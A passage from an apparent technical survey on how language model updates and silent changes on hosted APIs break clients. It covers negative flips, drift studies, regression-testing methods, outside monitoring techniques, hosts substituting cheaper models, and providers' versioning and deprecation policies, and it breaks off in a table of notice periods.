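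NFR = P(new model wrong | old model right) = 60/800 = 7.5%

Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, divide by all cases, which gives 6%. The choice of denominator can matter a great deal. When they compared two of Microsoft's small models, Phi 1 and Phi 1.5, on school maths problems, negative flips made up only 2.0% of all cases. But Phi 1 had solved only 3.4% of the problems, so Phi 1.5 failed on about 59% of the problems Phi 1 had solved. A client that already relies on the old model's correct answers needs to know this second percentage.

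Some flips are due to chance. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) therefore sampled several answers to each question and looked for changes too large to be random. Comparing a single answer from each model missed 42% of the questions on which behaviour had reliably changed.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known comparison, now mainly of historical interest, is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, on eight tasks. The table gives GPT-4's results on seven of them. On the eighth, a set of visual puzzles, GPT-4 improved by about 2 points.

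| Task and measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime from composite numbers, accuracy | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy" numbers (a digit puzzle), accuracy | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions, share answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion surveys, share of questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Multi-step questions answered through an agent, exact matches | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Programming problems, code directly executable | 52.0% | 10.0% |
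| US medical licensing questions, accuracy | 86.6% | 82.4% |

The study compared two snapshots that OpenAI offered under separate labels, one from March and one from June. It shows how much could change for a client that moved from the March snapshot to the June one, or whose alias did so automatically. It provides no evidence of change within a snapshot, which Chauvin and colleagues and others look for by monitoring one label over time. People often misread it as proof that a model changed while its version stayed the same. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026), for example, states that the fall from 52% to 10% happened "without any version change".

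The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected in AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a model's behaviour can change without any loss of ability. The first version of the study had tested the models only on prime numbers. According to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023), Narayanan and Kapoor found that the March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model almost always guessed "composite", so the apparent decline disappeared on composite numbers.

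The revised study used 500 numbers of each kind and still found a large drop in accuracy, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The prompt told the model to reason step by step. GPT-4's average reply fell from 638 characters in March to about 4 in June, so the newer version was evidently skipping the steps. Without that instruction, even the March version scored only 59.6%. These results partly support Narayanan and Kapoor, who concluded that users needed slightly different prompts to bring out the same ability. But a client that kept the old prompt would still have received less accurate answers on this task.

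The code result is similar. The researchers submitted answers to 50 easy programming problems to an online judge, and counted an answer as directly executable if it was valid Python and passed the judge's tests. Although the prompt asked for code only, the June version of GPT-4 tended to put rows of quotation marks around its code, which make it display neatly on a web page but stop Python from running it. After the researchers removed such additions, 70% of the June answers passed, compared with 52% of the March ones. The June model was better at solving these problems, and the fall in directly executable answers was entirely due to formatting.

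This is still a behavioural break for a client that runs the output directly, because the same request now gets working code one time in ten instead of about half the time. A client that already removed such marks would have seen an improvement. The agent task shows the reverse effect. In March, GPT-4 often failed to use the reply format the agent software required, so the software could discard a correct answer as unreadable.

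### One update, different prompts

The effect of an update also depends on the prompt. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, asked five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family to label online comments and GitHub discussions as toxic or non-toxic. Of their four prompts, two gave a short instruction before or after the text, one defined toxicity in detail, and one added two worked examples.

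The five models form ten pairs of an older and a newer model. With four prompts and two datasets, that makes 80 comparisons, and accuracy fell in 47 of them (58.8%). Some pairs skip several releases, which a careful client might avoid doing, but accuracy also fell in 16 of the 32 comparisons between neighbouring releases.

One of these steps was from the March to the June 2023 snapshot of gpt-3.5-turbo. Accuracy on the online comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the first short prompt but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with the worked examples, so no single label for the update could have been right for both prompts.

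Over all updates, 10.9% of individual answers went from right to wrong. In 63.8% of these regressions, the model was completely consistent over 20 repeats of the question, so not all of them were borderline cases. In the GitHub data, 90% of the regressions were on toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the set.

The update from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 raised average accuracy by 11.8 points on the online comments but lowered it by 16.8 points on the GitHub discussions. Ma and colleagues suspect the new training method. It may have made the model label fewer things toxic, which would improve accuracy on the online comments, 96% of which were harmless, and reduce it on the GitHub discussions, where toxic cases were common.

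Ma and colleagues recommend regression testing on meaningful groups of cases, or "slices", and failing an update only if a slice's score drops by more than a set amount. In ordinary software, one failed test usually points to a fault, but a model update changes too many single answers for that rule to work. An overall average can also hide a decline in one slice. A moderation team might therefore reject an update if accuracy on toxic discussions fell by 2 points, even if total accuracy rose. The team would also have to record which prompt it tested with which model, and repeat each test to allow for random variation.

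Recent models show the same dependence on prompts. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had models grade how well passages answered search queries, and compared the grades with human ones. One prompt asked for a grade directly, and another made the model work through a list of questions first. On the 2019 test set, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini cut accuracy from 55.8% to 35.6% with the direct prompt, but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% with the question-list prompt.

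Deployers can respond by rewriting prompts. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the company Tursio runs its tests on a new model, rewrites the prompts behind any failures, and repeats this until every test passes. Tursio then runs a wider set of regression tests. The company's first migration took a couple of months, but the procedure has since cut that to a couple of weeks.

### Training a model to keep the old answers

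Someone with access to the weights can try to prevent negative flips. Echterhoff and colleagues propose MUSCLE, a method for deployers who train an adapter for a task and then need a new one because the base model has changed. The deployers first train the new adapter in the usual way, then train a copy of it further on the same examples, using the old model as a guide where the copy makes mistakes.

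The method works token by token. If the copy's most likely next token is correct, training pulls its probabilities towards those of the ordinary new model. If it is wrong, training pulls them towards those of the old model. Let *mᵢ* be 1 when the copy gets token *i* wrong and 0 otherwise, and let *D* measure how far the copy's probabilities are from another model's. Training then minimises the average over *n* tokens:

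Loss = (1/*n*) Σ [*mᵢ* · *D*(old, copy) + (1 − *mᵢ*) · *D*(new, copy)]

The table shows some of the results on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible ending to a passage, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Negative flips are shown as percentages of all cases.

| Update and test | Old accuracy | New accuracy | With MUSCLE | Flips, ordinary update | Flips, MUSCLE |
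|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2, HellaSwag | 72.7% | 72.9% | 79.5% | 10.3% | 6.1% |
| Llama 1 to 2, GSM8K | 24.5% | 33.1% | 36.7% | 8.5% | 7.6% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, HellaSwag | 69.8% | 78.0% | 77.9% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, GSM8K | 30.0% | 48.2% | 50.7% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5, GSM8K | 3.4% | 30.0% | 27.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The first row contains the paper's main result, a 40% reduction in negative flips. It also best illustrates the problem, because the ordinary update barely changed accuracy while one case in ten went from right to wrong. Higher accuracy explains some of the reduction, since a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer chances to get a previously correct case wrong. But total errors fell by only about 24%, so MUSCLE also seems to specifically preserve the old model's correct answers.

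The method did less well in the other rows. It slightly increased flips in one case, and it reduced accuracy when the old model was too weak to be a useful guide. It also requires the old model, the new model and the task's training data, so a deployer that rents a closed model can't use it.

### Agents, tools and structured output

Agents and other programs that read a model's output can fail in more ways than a person reading a chat reply. Chishti and colleagues gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, and ran each prompt three to five times. Database and authentication functions stayed fairly stable, but structured output did not. For example, Opus 4.5 wrapped results in an extra object that described them, and some models added explanations when the prompt asked for code only.

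These failures resemble GPT-4's problem with quotation marks in 2023, so the problem didn't end with that generation of models. However, this was a small manual test through Anthropic's website, and the site's harness may have affected the results. Some comparisons were also between a small model and a large one, which isn't an ordinary update.

A tool layout that works with one model can fail with another. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) compares nine models on 32 arrangements of tools. Merging several tools into one generally did more harm than splitting one into several, and one nested form of merging lowered every model's score by 19 to 73 points. When an action required several dependent calls, most models from earlier generations failed, often almost completely, and only the newest generation succeeded. A tool developer who tests only with the newest models could therefore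 publish a new layout that breaks agents built on older ones. Similarly, a deployer that returns to an older model may find that its tools no longer work.

An agent may also keep notes from earlier sessions, which a new model will have to read. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) recommends treating an upgrade as a migration of that memory. This means testing the new model on the old notes, rebuilding the search index completely and, where policy allows, keeping the original history in case the notes are missing something.

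Few public projects appear to check this much. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub for code changes that moved applications off retired OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models, and matched 5,139 of them to official announcements. Only 8% changed any prompts, and 4.5% mentioned an evaluation or a set of regression tests in their description. Developers may test without mentioning it, but by Kim's count at most 11% of the changes added a line of testing code.

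Some replacements also change the interface. A new model may reject the old setting for maximum output length, or any temperature other than the default, but these errors are at least easy to notice. The amount of work also varies with the application. The median change added 6 lines for applications that only send prompts, 63 for those with agents or tools, and 693 for those with fine-tuned models.

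Late migration makes a proper comparison harder. Kim estimates that 82% of migrations away from retired models came after the shutdown date. By then, clients can't run the old model, so they can count negative flips only if they saved its answers.

### Whether small version steps mean small changes

If model numbers worked like SemVer, a step from 3 to 3.1 should break less than a step from 2.5 to 3. The best data for checking this come from Sheng and Lu, who compared five pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and labelled each update as minor or as a new generation. The table shows the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model got wrong (negative flips). MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice tests, GSM8K and MATH contain maths problems, and HumanEval and MBPP contain programming tasks.

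| Update | Kind of step | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | minor | 29.1% | 29.4% | 8.1% | 20.0% | 19.8% | 10.1% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | minor | 28.3% | 30.2% | 23.6% | 55.2% | 23.3% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2 to 2.5 | minor | 27.4% | 44.9% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5 to 3 | new generation | 29.3% | 41.5% | 2.6% | 5.2% | 12.0% | 13.5% |
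| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | new generation | 24.7% | 47.2% | 4.9% | 17.7% | 25.4% | 12.9% |

Minor updates weren't reliably safer. On MMLU-Pro and MBPP, whether an update was major or minor made almost no difference, and on the maths tests the Mistral update caused the most regressions even though its version number changed only slightly. Five updates are too few to rule out a weak relationship between version numbers and regressions. The regression rates on the multiple-choice tests are probably higher than most clients would see, because the models had to answer without reasoning first. On GPQA they scored close to chance, so many of the correct answers that were lost after an update may have been lucky guesses.

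The new model's accuracy is a better guide than its version number to how many previously correct answers an update will break. On GSM8K, Qwen3 solved roughly 94% of the problems and broke 2.6% of those answers, while Mistral v0.3 solved about 55% and broke 23.6%. The other three updates fall in between on both measures. This is partly arithmetic, because a model that makes few mistakes can't break many answers. But many answers can break even when the gain in accuracy is small. Llama's accuracy on MMLU-Pro moved by only 0.6 points, yet 29.1% of its previously correct answers became wrong.

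Two other studies offer slightly more evidence that version numbers reflect how much a model changes. Cacioli found reliable changes on 21% of questions after a minor Llama update and on 28% after a new generation of Qwen. The larger version change came with more changes, as expected, but this compares only one update of each kind, from different model families.

Yu and colleagues found negative flips, where a correct grade becomes incorrect, in only 2.3% of cases between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, compared with 28.0% between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, both with the direct prompt. The 28.0% must be a share of all grades, although they describe it as a share of the older model's correct grades. GPT-4o Mini was right about 58% of the time, so losing 28% of its correct grades would lower accuracy by at most 16 points, but accuracy fell by about 21. As a share of formerly correct grades,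 the rates are roughly 5% for the Gemini models and 48% for the GPT models.

The same change in version number can have very different effects on two models from one company. In Yu and colleagues' 2019 data, going from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 raised the Nano model's accuracy with the direct prompt from 41.0% to 51.1%, but the Mini model's accuracy stayed at about 35%.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) finds a similar contrast in the marking of essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a 1,000-point scale. From version 4.5 to 4.6, the average mark given by Claude Sonnet fell by 133 points and the average given by Claude Opus fell by 19. The step from Sonnet 4 to 4.5, which looks larger from the version numbers, had raised Sonnet's average by only 45 points. A school that used Sonnet to mark essays would have had good reason to treat 4.6 as a major release.

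Going back to an older version isn't necessarily safe either. With the direct prompt, Yu and colleagues found negative flips in 6.7% of cases when they moved from Llama 3 to 3.1, and in 21.8% when they moved from 3.1 back to 3. A client that has come to rely on the newer model could lose far more correct answers by reverting than it lost by upgrading.

A client could measure how much a model's answers have changed instead of relying on the version number. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) does this for 32 models from six families without needing to know which answers are correct. But a client can't tell from a large change which of its own cases will break. Sheng and Lu tested several signals for predicting individual negative flips, including the new model's confidence and various measures of disagreement between the two models, and none worked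 best for every task and update. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This clearly improved accuracy in only one of the three cases they examined, by 1.8 points. The gains were limited because the old model got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly.

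## Outside monitoring of hosted models

A client can run an old and a new model on the same tasks only if it knows there is a new one. Outsiders can look for silent changes by sending a service the same requests at intervals and comparing the answers. The main difficulty is that the answers vary even when nothing has changed.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Random sampling of tokens explains much of the variation. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score, so the same request should get the same reply, but in practice it often doesn't. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 questions at this setting to several services that host open models and to copies of the models they ran themselves. The services' replies never exactly matched those from the researchers' copies.

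Rounding is part of the cause. A computer that kept only three digits would calculate 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 as 100 if it added from left to right, because it would round away each 0.4 in turn. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 101. Real hardware keeps more digits, but a language model does so many additions that their order can slightly change its scores.

A service processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the order in which the software adds numbers depends on the size of the batch. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab blames the changing load on the service as the main reason identical requests get different results. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but users can't choose which batch their request joins.

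Answers can vary for reasons other than batching. In the experiments for *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), every request ran alone, but the answer could still depend on whether the software reused stored computation for the beginning of the prompt. Successive requests may also go to different kinds of hardware.

These differences are usually tiny. At temperature zero, they change a token only when the top two candidates have nearly equal scores, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the variation is negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Because a single changed reply proves little, an outsider has to compare many replies.

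### Log-probability tracking

Some services return more than text. With each token of the reply, they give the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates, meaning the logarithms of their probabilities. A probability of 50% has a log probability of about −0.69, and 1% has one of about −4.6. A single token of output can thus come with up to 20 numbers. Chauvin and colleagues use these numbers to compare two periods:

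1. Send a very short prompt, the letter "x", and ask for one token of output with its log probabilities. Repeat this until there are *N* responses from each period.
2. If a token is missing from one response's list, give it the lowest value in that list, since its true value can't be higher.
3. Average each token's log probability within each period.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average these differences over all the tokens. Call the result *S*.
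5. Pool the responses, shuffle them, split them into two random groups of *N* and calculate *S* again. Repeat this many times.

In symbols, if *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the average log probabilities of token *i* in the two periods and there are *n* tokens:

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*|

The table shows an invented example with three tokens.

| Token | Average in first period | Average in second period | Absolute difference |
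|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | −0.70 | −0.72 | 0.02 |
| "It" | −1.20 | −1.60 | 0.40 |
| "X" | −2.50 | −2.20 | 0.30 |

Here *S* is 0.24. The shuffling in step 5, called a permutation test, shows whether that is unusually large. If nothing has changed, it doesn't matter which period a response came from, so random groups should often differ by as much as the real ones. If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles give 0.24 or more, the *p*-value is 0.003, and ordinary variation is an unlikely explanation.

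Prompting a model with just the letter "x" could reveal a change in how it answers questions about refunds, because fine-tuning and quantisation typically alter weights throughout the model, which slightly shifts its response to almost any prompt. Longer prompts improved detection by only about one percentage point.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They made 58 altered copies of each by fine-tuning it, removing weights or adding random noise. They measured accuracy by the AUC, which is the probability that comparing the original with an altered copy gives a higher score than comparing the original with itself. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

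| Method | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing (compares longer replies) | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the clearest advantage of log-probability tracking is its lower cost. The costs are for one reply to each prompt every hour at GPT-4.1's prices. Each test in the benchmark used 20 replies per prompt, so $0.14 pays for hourly sampling but not for a full set of new replies every hour.

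Log-probability tracking was also better at finding small changes. It reliably detected the removal of about one weight in a thousand, while the algebra questions required the removal of one in 16 and Model Equality Testing required half. It could often detect a single step of fine-tuning. All three methods had trouble with LoRA, a common way of training adapters, because it alters the model much less. After one step of LoRA, the weights of one small model had moved about 3,000 times less than with ordinary fine-tuning.

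The benchmark may be somewhat easier than real monitoring. The researchers imitated a busy service by mixing in other prompts, but a commercial service may also switch between different kinds of hardware. Many services don't return log probabilities at all. On OpenRouter, a gateway to models from many providers, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded did so. (An endpoint here is one model as served by one provider.)

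### Suspected changes on commercial services

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints from seven providers.

They had no independent record of when the providers had changed something, so they set a strict alarm threshold. Each hour they calculated *S* for two adjacent windows of 24 responses. They reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its running average over 100 values. A looser rule would have been hard to use because of false alarms. They tracked the endpoints for a combined 42.8 years, or about 375,000 hours, so a test with a 5% false alarm rate would have raised nearly 19,000 false alarms even if nothing had changed.

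The strict rule also made the field study far less sensitive than the benchmark. For *S* to exceed 1.0, the typical token's probability has to rise or fall by a factor of about 2.7, which a single step of fine-tuning would probably not cause. A provider that moved its traffic to a new model gradually over a week might also go undetected, because adjacent windows would never differ much. The 37 alarms therefore can't serve as an estimate of how many changes there were.

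The table gives the results for some of the providers. Tracking time is the total for all of a provider's endpoints.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Changes per endpoint per year | Tracking time in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 0.9 | 8.2 |
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 0.8 | 13.0 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
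| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| All ten providers | 37 | 189 | 0.86 | 42.8 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. The researchers tracked more of these models, but that only partly explains the difference, because OpenAI and xAI, which mainly sell closed models, accounted for 23% of the tracking time and only one suspected change. A client that rents an open model from a host therefore can't count on it staying the same, as it would if the client kept its own copy of the files.

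At the average rate, OpenAI's endpoints would have had about six alarms. They had none, which is probably not just luck, but OpenAI could still have made smaller changes that stayed below the threshold.

OpenAI's older API returns a "system fingerprint" with each reply, a short code that is supposed to identify the configuration that produced it. In a later study, *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 of these codes from March to May 2026 by sending one fixed prompt to six model names. Even the most stable name, the dated snapshot gpt-4o-2024-05-13, returned 37 different codes, and the alias gpt-4.1 returned 223. For every name, the most common code accounted for at most 18.8% of the replies.

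Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the codes can't tie a test result to one fixed system, even for a dated snapshot. The codes don't show that the weights changed 37 times. OpenAI doesn't publicly document exactly what the code depends on, and a service that spreads requests over many machines could return many codes for the same weights. The codes also aren't a long-term solution, because OpenAI has deprecated the field and left it out of its newer API.

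In the log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues asked four of the providers about earlier alarms but learned little about what had happened. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

### Tests that need only text

If a service hides its log probabilities, an outsider has to work from the text of its replies. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for whether two services give the same distribution of replies. The auditor collects about ten replies to each of 25 prompts from both the hosted model and a trusted reference, such as a copy of the published weights. The auditor then compares pairs of replies to the same prompt and counts the positions where they match. If both sets come from the same model, a hosted reply should match a reference reply about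 as often as two hosted replies, or two reference replies, match each other. The auditor uses a permutation test to judge whether the difference between these match rates is too large to be chance.

In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it caught a typical alteration about three times in four. The alterations included quantisation and hidden watermarks in the text. The lower score in Chauvin and colleagues' benchmark is consistent with this result, because many of the changes there were much smaller.

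In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints where nine companies hosted four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven of the endpoints gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed them all. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI. Each audit cost less than $1. The study compared hosts with the published weights, so an endpoint that failed may have been different from the start rather than changed later.

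*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that checks for changes over time using only the first token of each reply. The method searches for "border inputs", prompts for which the two most likely first tokens have almost exactly the same probability. At temperature zero, random variation in serving makes the service return sometimes one token and sometimes the other. Even a small change to the model can make one token clearly more likely, and the service then returns that token every time.

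To find border inputs, the researchers send very short prompts three times each and keep those that get more than one answer. They then collect 50 reference replies to each of five border inputs, and later compare three new replies to each input with its reference replies. When two answers are equally likely, three replies will all match by chance a quarter of the time, so matching replies to one prompt on one day are weak evidence of a change. In the field study, they counted only shifts that lasted at least four days.

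On a larger version of the earlier benchmark, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly tests costing $2.20 a year. The next-best text-only method reached 0.61 at the same cost. Model Equality Testing could reach 0.88, but cost $67 a year.

The researchers monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them. The company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. A customer who hadn't read the changelog could have kept requesting a 7-billion-parameter model by name and received answers from one with 14 billion.

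| Method | What the service must provide | What the auditor compares it with | Cost | Endpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | Earlier replies | $0.14 a year for hourly readings | 29 of 189 in over four months |
| Model Equality Testing | Text of replies | Published weights or earlier replies | Under $1 per audit | 11 of 31 in summer 2024 |
| Border inputs | First token at temperature zero | Earlier replies | $2.20 a year for hourly tests | 8 of 53 in 23 days |

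Eight changes in 23 days is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, almost three times the rate in the log-probability study. The border-input study used a different alarm rule and favoured cheap endpoints, so the higher rate doesn't mean that silent changes became more common. The method also doesn't work on every endpoint. A separate search of 131 endpoints found border inputs on at most 78%, and the method couldn't be used on two others because they hid the start of their output.

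### Hosts that substitute another model

A host may also deliberately serve a cheaper model than the one it advertises. This is harder to catch than a routine update because the host has a reason to hide it. Cai and colleagues tried several kinds of test against such a host and found weaknesses in every kind that relies on text.

Classifiers trained to tell an original model's writing from that of a quantised copy did no better than guessing. Benchmark scores were little help either, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test and a copy with 8-bit weights scored 77.8%. Asking the model what it is reveals at most its family, and a hidden system prompt can make it give a false name.

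Model Equality Testing rarely detected quantisation on smaller models. It did better on larger ones, but a host could defeat it by sending only some requests to the quantised copy. When that copy answered 20% of requests, the test flagged the host about as often as it would flag an honest one. Gao and colleagues had found the test effective at detecting 8-bit copies, so its power seems to depend heavily on the model and the test conditions.

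Cai and colleagues consider log probabilities the strongest evidence that software alone can provide, but a host can stop returning them. In March 2025, OpenAI's API returned the top 20 and Anthropic's returned none. A host can also recognise test prompts and send only those to the real model. A request for one token in reply to "x" would be particularly easy to spot.

Despite these weaknesses, audits have found suspicious hosts. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (*Real Money, Fake Models*, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the official service isn't available. They found 17 such services in use in 187 research papers and tested 24 endpoints from three of them. Eleven of the 24 failed a check that compares a model's replies with those of known models. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through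 Google's own API and about 37% through the shadow services.

Zhang and colleagues report substitution only where an endpoint's replies match those of a specific other model, because worse answers alone could come from an unstable service. Even then, they call the match supporting evidence, not proof.

The newest audits are cheap enough for an individual user. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), Miao, Huang and colleagues ask a service to choose from a short list of options such as letters, numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, so the frequencies of their choices form a recognisable pattern. An audit takes 250 requests. It cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models the researchers priced, and its result was correct more than 99.5% of the time for each of them. The user also needs to collect 5,000 reference replies from a trusted source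 of the real model.

That accuracy applies only if the settings stay the same. Miao and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the instructions or settings around it. When they added a request such as answering in lowercase, DeepSeek Flash failed at least 99% of the audits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was more robust, but minor changes still made it fail up to 31% of the time. One extra line in a system prompt could easily lead a user to accuse an honest host of fraud.

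Using even less text makes a single check less reliable. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes an identity check based on one-token replies. The data came from 165 models and cost less than $35 to collect. At the setting where false alarms and missed substitutions are equally common, each occurs 7.3% of the time. A client that ran the check every week would average nearly four false alarms a year with an honest host.

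### Alarms, causes and broken clients

All these tests detect a difference in output, which can have many causes. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested several causes one at a time in controlled trials. Their monitor sends 800 short requests every few hours and compares the replies with an earlier set. It raised an alarm at the next check after a change of model, serving software or quantisation, but took 18 checks to detect a small cut in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6. The alarm doesn't indicate which change triggered it.

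In December 2025, the monitor flagged a model hosted by Parasail. The company confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had switched to another hardware supplier. One alarm in the log-probability study, for a model hosted by Chutes, probably had a more trivial cause. The probabilities stayed the same but the text of the tokens changed, which suggests a superficial change to the table that converts the model's tokens into text.

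An alarm also doesn't show that a client will break. In Gao and colleagues' audit, the measured distance between two services accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the difference between their scores on programming problems (R² = 0.392). Log-probability tracking also gives every listed token equal weight. A token whose probability rises from 0.01% to 0.03% adds as much to *S* as one that rises from 20% to 60%, but users would almost never notice the first change.

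However, a client shouldn't ignore an alarm just because the weights are probably the same, since a change in the serving software can also break its product. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

A monitor can miss changes that matter to users. Chauvin and colleagues point out that their method would miss a provider shortening replies at busy times if the first token stayed the same. A shop whose assistant needs to give complete refund instructions might notice at once. The shop's prompts may also be sensitive to a change that hardly affects the model's response to the letter "x".

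Monitoring is therefore most useful for deciding when to run more expensive tests. Running its own tests every hour could cost a deployer far more than monitoring does. An alarm from the monitor gives the deployer a reason to test its own prompts that day. The deployer still needs occasional tests when there is no alarm, because the monitor may miss changes that matter.

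## Providers' versioning promises and incident reports

Outside monitoring can show that a hosted model's replies have changed, but usually only the provider knows why. Providers' documentation describes what should stay the same under a given model name, and after some failures providers publish an explanation of what went wrong.

### Fixed names and moving names

Before the Claude 4.6 generation, Anthropic gave models dated snapshot names, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, and shorter aliases, such as claude-sonnet-4-5. In October 2025, Anthropic typically moved an alias to a new snapshot within a week of its release, and it recommended the dated names for production. From generation 4.6 on, the undated name refers to a specific snapshot. Anthropic promises that it "does not update the weights or configuration" behind an existing name, and that an updated version gets a new name.

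claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias and claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, although their names look alike. The old aliases seldom had a newer snapshot to point to, since Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists only one snapshot for each model from Claude 4 on. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had two snapshots with the same version number, dated June and October 2024.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a snapshot lets a client lock in a version "so that performance and behavior remain consistent". Taken literally, this promise is broader than Anthropic's because it covers the model's behavior as well as the files behind it, but it is vaguer about which layers stay the same. The only name OpenAI lists for the model is gpt-6-astra, which has no date. An undated name can be either a snapshot or an alias, so developers have to look up each one. GPT-4o's undated name was an alias, but according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6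 Sol*, gpt-5.6-sol is a snapshot and gpt-5.6 is an alias that points to it.

Other model names are meant to point to different models over time. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI updated chat-latest, which follows the newest model in ChatGPT, and recommended the GPT-6 models for production. OpenAI's changelog calls chat-latest a "snapshot", even though the model behind the name changes. After OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model in June 2025, Ted Sanders, a research manager at the company, wrote that the weights were the same and that a changed model would get a new name in the API. He made an explicit exception for chatgpt-4o-latest (quoted in Willison, 2025).

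In late 2025, Google's documentation for its Gemini models made a similar division. It said that stable names usually didn't change, and that Google could point a "latest" alias to a different model after two weeks' notice by email. The word "usually" made Google's commitment looser than Anthropic's.

### Model numbers without a compatibility rule

OpenAI applies semantic versioning to the software libraries that developers use to call its API, but not to its models. As of August 2025, the *Backward compatibility* section of its API reference includes changes in how models respond to prompts between snapshots among its examples of non-breaking changes. OpenAI warns that the same system prompt could work differently with gpt-4o-2024-08-06 than with gpt-4o-2024-05-13, and recommends pinning model snapshots and testing.

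This agrees with a literal reading of SemVer but is of little use to a client. Under this rule, even the formatting change that stopped most of GPT-4's code answers from running in June 2023 would count as non-breaking.

Anthropic calls 4.5 a "minor version" of Claude, but it advises thorough testing before any move to a replacement model. Claude 4.6 accepted requests that set the temperature, or either of two related sampling settings, to a non-default value, but from Claude 4.7 on, the API returns an error for such requests. SemVer would require a new major number for this change, even though only the minor number changed. The change also rules out outside monitoring methods that need a temperature of zero. In October 2026, Anthropic released a new version of the API, labelled 2026-10-21, that removed the three settings for every model. The API's version label is therefore a more reliable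 sign of an incompatible interface change than the model's version number.

### How long a fixed name lasts

A snapshot works only until its provider retires it. Both companies publish minimum notice periods.

| Provider | Kind of model | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Generally available | 6 months |
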